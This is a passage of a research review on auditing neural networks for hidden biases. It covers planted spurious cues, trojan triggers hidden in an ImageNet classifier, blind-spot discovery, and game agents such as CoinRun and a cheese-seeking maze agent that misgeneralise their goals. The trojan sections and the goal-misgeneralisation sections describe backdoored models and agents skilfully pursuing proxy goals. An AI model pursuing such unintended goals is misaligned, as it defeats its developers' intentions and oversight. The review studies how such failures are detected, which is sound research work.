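InsideBias has an advantage over testing the answers alone when the differences in accuracy are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting gaps like those in its six biased networks from the answers, a tester would need between about 440 and 3,100 photographs per group. The commercial products had much larger gaps, which were not hard to detect from the answers. Microsoft's product made errors on 20.8% of darker women and IBM's on 34.7%, so 13 photographs for Microsoft's and 8 for IBM's would have given at least a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. A tester would want more photographs than that to be sure of a difference between groups.

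Both approaches require someone to suspect which groups matter and to label photographs by group. Someone who used InsideBias to compare only men with women, or only darker with lighter faces, could have missed a problem concentrated among darker-skinned women, as the earlier output tests did. Risser and colleagues warn that a hidden source of bias may not show up clearly in a network's internal representation, because the information may be spread over many variables.

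Lack of access to the networks is the larger obstacle. In 2017, Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label for each face, and IBM added a confidence score. Buolamwini and Gebru could not change the decision threshold or read activations. Zhang and colleagues' attribute-pair analysis, developed at about the same time, also requires access to the network. Only the companies could have used such methods, but they also had the training images and could instead have counted the darker-skinned women in them, or measured accuracy on a few hundred more portraits. Even the National Physical Laboratory, working for the government department that had bought the software, tested only its outputs.

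A table of errors is also easier to act on. The police chiefs could choose a threshold because the laboratory had measured false matches at several thresholds, whereas a ratio of 0.83 does not show where to set one. They already knew about the bias when they went back to the lower threshold, so an earlier warning from the model's internal representations might not have changed their decision.

There is very little evidence that inspection would have caught these biases. No published study seems to have run InsideBias on any of the three commercial products or on the police software. The InsideBias experiments used networks with fewer than 700,000 parameters and an imbalance that the researchers created deliberately. They also tested gender classification, while a face search system typically turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. False matches arise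 when different people's lists are too similar, and nobody has shown that weak activations predict this. An auditor could measure the similarity directly by comparing photographs of different people within each group, but the software already reports it as the match score.

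## Planted biases and blind tests of the inspection methods

Because nobody knows every bias in a real classifier, some researchers plant one and check whether an inspection method finds it. If they also inspect networks without the bias, they can count false alarms. Inspection methods have made well-known discoveries, such as that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, but they do much worse in these tests than those discoveries would suggest.

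### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They planted a hospital tag ("MGH"), a pair of vertical stripes or a background blur in the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the images from the "pre-puberty" class.

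A network trained on such images may still ignore the signal, so the team measured each network's reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the target class, added the signal, and calculated

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the target class.

If the tag changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 900 of 1,000 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. The team called a network biased if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The study doesn't cover networks with scores in between.

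They then compared the explanations that each inspection method produced for biased and normal networks, using three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a biased network's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the explanations of a biased and a normal network for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because a tester who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
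- The false-alarm measure compares the explanations of a normal and a biased network for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal network would look biased too.

### Heat maps

The team tested four feature attribution methods. The simplest maps the gradient of the class score for each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients works like the Expected Gradients method used on the COVID-19 detectors, but starts from a black image. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while working backwards through the network. To compare two maps, the team used a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were:

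| Signal | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur | Known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur | Cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur | False alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

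The maps of both biased and normal networks highlighted the tag when the image contained one. For dogs, the similarity between a normal network's map and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.73 to 0.81, although adding the tag hardly ever changed that network's answer. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew about it.

Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm values. Earlier work that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that maps from such methods depend little on a network's higher layers, which would explain why the maps look alike for biased and normal networks.

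The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. It concludes that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, yet three of the four methods have values below 0.4, which should count in their favour by the paper's own definition. Two unbiased networks trained from different random starts may also produce different maps, so without a comparison between two normal networks, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tag.

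### Concepts and training examples

Been Kim, one of the study's co-authors, had introduced concept activation vectors with other colleagues in 2018. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activation space that stands for something a person can name, such as stripes. To find it, one trains a linear probe at one layer to separate images with stripes from images without them, and takes the probe's weights as the vector v. The next step tests whether the network's answer depends on stripes, by calculating

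S = ∇f(a) · v,

where a stands for the layer's activations and f for the score of one class. If S is positive, a small step towards "stripes" raises that score. The full method, TCAV, reports the share of a class's images for which S is positive.

For the hand X-rays, the team used six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, and added the planted signals as concepts. When they tested the tag or the stripes directly, TCAV distinguished biased from normal networks, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it had trouble with the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between biased and normal networks, so a tester who hadn't thought of the tag would not have been alerted to the bias.

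If a tester suspects the tag, a simpler test is to paste it onto other images and count how many answers change. The team had used this behavioural test, called the spurious score, to decide which networks were biased. TCAV is more useful for cues that are hard to add to an image or remove from it.

The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. The influence of training image xᵢ on test image xₜ is

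I = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted for more. For a biased network and a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. The tester still has to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. Meanwhile, a larger share of these images came from the correct class, which could make the biased network look more trustworthy than a normal one.

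### Two hundred people

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. It explicitly warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the network's predictions. The table shows the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

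| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Biased network, no warning | Biased network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the biased network only when they had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rather than the results of another method.

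Two of the explanation methods may have helped people who received no warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the biased network from 4 to 3, while the normal network's rating stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone could choose it without noticing the signal. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they seem to have made people doubt both networks. People who received the warning but saw only predictions rated the biased network above the normal one, so the warning alone did not help them.

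### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain evidence of an unknown bias, even if people miss it. They also tested the earlier measures on artificial heat maps of pure noise. The known-signal measure was 0.965 and the other two were 0.996, so high similarity does not show that a map contains any information about the network.

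Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier. For each planted artifact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which of the remaining 60 were biased. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5.

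| Image collection | Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Heat maps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| dSprites | Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes (solid objects) | Heat maps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3dshapes | Influential training images | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes | Extracted concepts | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

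This is a good answer to the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown bias, but not to the practical objection. The classifier learned from 140 networks labelled for whether they had this particular artifact, while an auditor usually has one network and no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues do not report whether a classifier trained on networks with a stripe can recognise a network with a square, which would be closer to finding an unknown bias. They also accept that people often cannot see the evidence.

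It is unclear what the classifier relies on. For an image without the artifact, from a class that never had it, an ideal heat map would look the same for both kinds of network, so the classifier could only guess. Yet on 3dshapes it was right at least 98% of the time on such images. It must have used some side effect of the bias, and nobody knows whether that side effect would appear in other networks.

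An accuracy of 80% would also produce many false alarms in practice if biased networks were rarer than in this experiment, where half were biased. If only one network in 20 had the bias, and the classifier was right 80% of the time for both biased and unbiased networks, only about 17% of its warnings would be correct.

### Triggers hidden in an ImageNet classifier

A trojan is a planted association between a specific feature, the trigger, and a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The team relabelled some training photographs that contained a fork as "cicada". Adding the trigger to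 new images produced the planted answer 92% to 98% of the time for patches, 82% to 100% for styles, and 31% to 43% for objects.

"Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools" tested 16 feature attribution methods on images that contained a patch, and measured how well each method's heat map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Printed letters have sharp edges, which may partly explain why the heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' study highlighted the tag in normal networks.

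Attribution needs an image that already contains the trigger. Feature synthesis methods instead generate an image, or a patch to paste into one, that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven of these methods by how much the generated images helped people identify the triggers. On average, the most helpful method adjusts the internal settings of an image generator until it produces a patch that works on many images. The synthesis methods did more than attribution with less information, but the team concluded that they still had much room for improvement. People often cannot describe the generated features, so the team added a method that searches for natural images to paste into others.

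The task was easier than a real audit because the methods were aimed at a wrong answer that was already known. For triggers that worked on only one class of image, the methods also started from that class. An auditor without this information would have to try all 1,000 ImageNet categories. At ten generated images per category, a person would have to look at 10,000 images for each method.

### Groups of mistakes

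Blind-spot discovery methods look for groups of similar images on which a network does badly. Krishnakumar and colleagues' clusters of mistakes and Singla and colleagues' decision trees are examples. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built SpotCheck to test such methods on networks whose blind spots they knew completely. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes, which a network has to classify by whether they contain a square. SpotCheck creates a blind spot by mislabelling every training picture that has a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle.

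They calculated two rates:

- discovery rate = true blind spots found / all true blind spots
- false discovery rate = reported groups that match no true blind spot / all reported groups

A reported group matches a blind spot if a large enough share of the group's images belong to the blind spot. A blind spot counts as found if the groups that match it together contain enough of its images. Suppose a network has three blind spots and a method reports ten groups. If the method finds two of the blind spots and four of its groups match none, it has found 67% of the blind spots, and 40% of its groups are false discoveries.

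Plumb and colleagues also proposed their own method, PlaneSpot. It takes the activations of the network's last hidden layer for all images of one class, compresses them to two numbers per image, and adds the network's confidence as a third. It then clusters the images and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. In 100 synthetic set-ups, PlaneSpot matched or outperformed earlier methods in many cases, and experiments on 100,000 photographs from MS COCO showed similar trends. The team did not calculate the false discovery rate for set-ups in which a method found no true blind spot, so the published rates may be too low.

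Methods that search for errors can also exaggerate a weakness. Suppose a network recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. Such a method may return only the 10% that the network misses, and a user could conclude that the network never recognises a zebra next to a person.

PlaneSpot uses internal representations only to organise mistakes that a behavioural test has already found. It needs labelled images from the blind spot, so it cannot give a warning when the test set contains none.

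### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a biased network:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
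- P-ClArC uses a concept activation vector to remove the unwanted cue from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that vector.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) builds on the generated images that Bender and colleagues use to reveal shortcuts. Those in which a teacher finds the relevant feature unchanged become new training images with the original label.

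The study used five datasets. In Squares, the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background. In CelebA Smiling, the cue is the opacity of a watermark. In CelebA Blond it is gender, and in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, it is the colour cast of each hospital's slides. Follicles has a natural cue, size, because more mature ovarian follicles tend to be larger. The first four datasets each came in two versions, one with the cue skewed in both classes (A) and one with it skewed in only one (B).

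Each training set except Follicles had 800 images, with eight from each rare group. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. Every method received the true group labels except CFKD, which does not need them.

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares A | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
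| Squares B | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling A | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling B | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond A | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond B | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17 A | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17 B | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
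| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD was best in six of the nine cases, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. Bender co-invented CFKD, so this test is not independent. CFKD also had a very good teacher, a second network trained on balanced data. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images, four altered versions of each of 1,000 training and validation images. On Follicles, the only dataset with a natural bias, CFKD beat DFR by 1.2 points, which doesn't mean much on a test set of about 150 images.

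Delzer and Bender's results with SpRAy, the heat-map clustering method that had isolated the copyright tag, are more informative about finding biases. They used SpRAy to identify the images that contained the cue. It was almost perfect on Squares, but in four of the nine cases they could not obtain usable labels. On Smiling A, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the rare group with a bold watermark, but only six of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They knew what the cue was, and doubted that someone who didn't could have repeated their results.

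SpRAy also found cues that nobody had planted. It grouped Camelyon17 images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and CelebA Blond images by background colour. Strictly, these count as false alarms, but both may have been real shortcuts that arose by chance in a small sample. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks used them, so the number of false alarms is uncertain.

Some newer tests with planted cues measure only how well a method removes the cue. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) put watermarks on every training image of the digit six. Their method breaks images into simple visual elements and removes those that overlap most with the watermark. Networks retrained on the cleaned images came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained without watermarks. But the researchers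 gave the method a mask showing where each watermark was, so it did not have to find the watermarks itself.

### Do planted biases resemble natural ones?

Planted biases are mostly stronger and simpler than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that changed their answer more than 85% of the time. Among natural biases, the logo that affected CLIP's recognition of trucks lowered the model's accuracy by less than five percentage points, and the palm trees and carts in the "ox" pictures rarely caused a mistake on their own. SpotCheck's networks have almost zero accuracy inside a blind spot because the training labels there are wrong, whereas natural shortcuts usually come with correct labels.

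A planted cue also tends to have a clear location, which researchers need in order to define an ideal heat map. The signal that reveals a patient's race in an X-ray has no such location. The blur and the gender cue in CelebA Blond are more like that signal, and the inspection methods did badly on both.

Planted biases can be harder to find than natural ones because they can be rarer. Casper and colleagues altered only one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style, whereas about a fifth of the horse pictures had the copyright tag. Someone who looks through enough horse pictures will come across the tag, but a tester may have no images that contain a rare trigger. This could partly explain why Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the tag without a warning while Adebayo's participants failed. Lapuschkin and colleagues were also specialists who examined many maps, and researchers rarely publish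 inspections that find nothing.

Most planted cues are strong and visible, so a method that misses them will probably also miss subtler natural ones. But finding a planted cue is much weaker evidence that a method will find natural ones.

### Behavioural testers on equal terms

None of these studies gave behavioural testers the same time and information as the people or programs inspecting the network. Adebayo and colleagues' control condition comes closest, but its participants only looked at predictions and could not choose images, edit them or group the errors. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of what a behavioural tester could have found. Casper and colleagues note that directly analysing a network's answers may work as well as attribution when the tester already has suitable images, but their experiment did not include testers who worked this way. Adebayo and colleagues also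 cite a large user study in which heat maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

A fair comparison would give two groups the same networks, images and amount of time. Both groups could run the networks on any image, including edited ones, but only one group could also see heat maps and activations. Neither group would know which networks were biased, and some networks would have no planted bias, so researchers could count false alarms. Audits of planted biases in language models come closer to this design, but nobody seems to have tried it with image classifiers.

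## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

When a shortcut fails, an image classifier that relies on it gives a wrong answer, but an agent (a system that chooses a series of actions) can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. The agent's failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and the standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

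### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent's network with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network over many plays of the game to make actions that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A generator produced 100,000 training levels with different layouts, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. But in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

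This is the same kind of dataset bias as cows always appearing on grass. "Move right" was a proxy goal, one that earned the same reward as the intended goal during training but led to different behavior later. Testing on new levels made the same way as the training levels could not have revealed it, because the coin would have been at the end of those too. Varying the layouts did not help either, because the coin's position never changed.

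The team then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels, or about 2,000, made the agents miss the coin far less often, and higher percentages helped more. The team also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see the coin and touched it only by accident. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin probably had some influence on its behaviour.

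A few exceptions in the training data do not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. In a second game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents found cheese in other places more often, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

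In another version of the maze, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. When later offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Someone who inspected the training data could notice that colour and shape both identified the goal, but could not tell which cue the agent would follow.

The proxy can also be a step towards the intended goal. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training, the game had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

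### Two definitions, and no single goal to find

Langosco and colleagues wanted to separate goal misgeneralisation from simple incompetence. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats the path as the work of an agent that seeks some reward R, and the other as the output of a device d, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R)

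p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d)

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the agent explanation (that the system is pursuing a goal) gives the path a higher probability than the alternative does. In a test on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the probability of the agent explanation was above 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each.

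*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader definition that covers any learning system. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if a little extra training or a suitable prompt is enough to make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the model as already achieving that goal without such help. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new situation is still capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not the intended one.

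The two definitions can give different results for the same behaviour. Suppose an agent could not detect a coin away from the end wall, even after a little extra training. Its run to the end would still be goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a lack of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition.

Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent a goal internally, and Langosco and colleagues' formula uses only the agent's path. An auditor who looks for a goal inside a network may therefore find none, even if the network's behaviour meets both definitions.

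In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, in which there were almost always monsters, then tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though not exclusively. The training games were compatible with a range of goals, from "prefer shields while there are monsters" to "always prefer shields", and the agent's behaviour fell between the two. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

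Another example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues prompted it with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model first asked for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question. This goal came from a bias in the prompt's examples, so nobody could have found that bias by examining the model's weights alone.

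### The features of a CoinRun network

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the inside of a CoinRun network before anyone had tried moving the coin. Such networks have two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability of completing the level. The critic guides the actor's training but does not choose actions.

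They applied integrated gradients, the attribution method that starts from a blank baseline, to a middle layer instead of the pixels. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise the resulting attribution scores as a few recurring features. The features corresponded to objects in the game, such as coins, circular saws and enemies moving left. Coins generally raised the critic's estimate, and saws and enemies lowered it. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%.

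Hilton and colleagues checked that the network used these features by removing two of them. They edited the weights of the next layer, using the same projection that removes a probe's direction from a network's activations. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
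| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

These effects are large and specific, so the network used the features. Removing the saw feature had about two fifths of the effect of making the saws invisible, which means the network could also detect saws in other ways.

Hilton and colleagues did not report removing the coin feature. The result would have been hard to interpret on ordinary levels, where an agent that could not detect the coin could still reach it by running to the end.

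When members of Langosco's team ran the published network on levels with the coin elsewhere, it also ignored the coin and went to the end, though a reader of this analysis might reasonably have concluded that the agent was looking for the coin. These levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so some of the graphics were also unfamiliar to the network.

Hilton and colleagues had already noticed a reason for caution: coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point each for the coin and the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both rules give the same estimates on every training level, but with only a coin in view, the estimate would rise by 1 point under the first rule and by 3 under the second.

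If the network added up its cues like this, attribution could distinguish the two rules, and an auditor could predict what would happen when the coin moved. But in a deep network, the response to the coin may depend on whether there is a wall beside it. Langosco's team found some evidence for this when they repeated the attribution on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no single feature detected coins in every context. However, they had chosen a new set of features from these levels, so they may have missed a weaker coin feature.

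Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in networks trained on many different levels. They proposed that such features tend to arise when the training data is varied enough. To test this, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged which features made sense. The table shows averages over the networks and the judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
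|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judges could partly guess how many levels each network had seen, and Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis unproven. Even if it is true, it offers little protection against goal misgeneralisation, since a network can have clear features and still learn the wrong goal. Varied layouts produced a readable coin feature, but the coin was still always at the end.

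### An actor and a critic with different goals

Langosco and colleagues also examined their own agent's critic, comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered too.

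The agent's goal appeared to be reaching the wall, so the team made the wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was typically highest just before the wall. An agent with that goal should have stopped there or turned back after passing through, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An auditor who examined only the critic would have identified the wrong proxy goal.

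An audit of features can reveal which cues are available to an agent. In CoinRun these include the coin and the wall, and testers can use a list of them to decide what to move. But to predict the failure, an audit has to reveal which cue the agent follows when they conflict. This is harder than determining whether a network uses a feature it encodes, which researchers disagreed about in the case of race in X-rays. An agent may use both the coin and the wall, in that changing either one changes its output, and still run past the coin every time. In CoinRun, researchers edited the level to find out which cue the agent followed.

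### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues went further in locating a goal inside a network. They studied one of the maze agents from Langosco's team, which had 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,200 mazes where the cheese was away from the corner. In each maze, the agent reached a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It went on to reach the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. A regression used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the split to the cheese. Its predictions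 were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the agent seems to respond to cheese that looks close, even when walls make the route long.

Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. They inspected the grids by eye and found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese. They then changed the activations in several ways to see how this affected the agent's behaviour.

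| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | Most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes |
| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place | Most likely action changed in 11% |
| Raise one activation in one channel | Average step probability towards the chosen square 0.647 |
| Raise one activation in each of the 11 channels | Average step probability 0.695 |
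| Put real cheese on the chosen square | Higher than with either edit |
| Subtract the "cheese vector" | Agent much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on heading for the cheese |
| Add the "top-right vector" | Agent more likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Agent no less likely to head for the corner |

The copying experiment shows that the channels affect the agent's actions mainly through the position of the cheese. The 11% shows that they also carry some other information.

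Editing a single activation out of 32,768 could redirect the agent, but it gave only partial control. The step probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to the chosen square. If every correct move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a wrong move about 1% of the time. It would reach the square more often than that because it can recover from wrong moves. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

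The cheese vector is the agent's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. The top-right vector is a similar difference between a maze and a version in which the agent can reach a higher point at the top right. Oddly, each vector works in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more often, as it should have if the vector stood for how much the agent wants cheese. The vector therefore seems to change what the agent detects more than what it prefers.

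The experiments give only limited evidence about the agent's goal. They locate a representation of where the cheese is and show that the network uses it, but they do not explain why the agent chooses the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. The regression on distances is still the best available predictor of that choice, and it requires no access to the network.

The experiments also do not show that inspection would have given an early warning, because Mini and colleagues chose this network after researchers already knew that it misgeneralised. Researchers have asked auditors to find the hidden objectives of language models without telling them what those objectives were, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on a game-playing agent.

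The method could still be useful in principle, because editing the channels creates a conflict between cheese and corner without a new maze. This has little value in a game, where moving the cheese is easier and works better. It might matter for systems whose developers cannot safely or cheaply create a situation that would reveal the wrong goal.

### Predicting preferences from training history

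Researchers can also try to predict an agent's goal from how it was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find a second one afterwards. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts.

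The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent had chosen colour over shape 89% of the time. An auditor therefore could not assume that shape outweighs colour for a new agent without testing it.

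Agents also continued to value the features of their first goal after learning a second one. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It assigns a value to each feature, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When an agent has a choice between objects A and B, the probability that it goes to A is

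exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The model simulates training by raising the value of the goal object until it reaches a target T. In a simplified version, where training on one feature doesn't affect any other, each of the goal's features gains

(its salience / total salience of the goal's features) × (T − the goal's current value).

Suppose T is 4, red and diamond have a salience of 1, cross has a salience of 3, and all values start at zero. The formula then gives these values:

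| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
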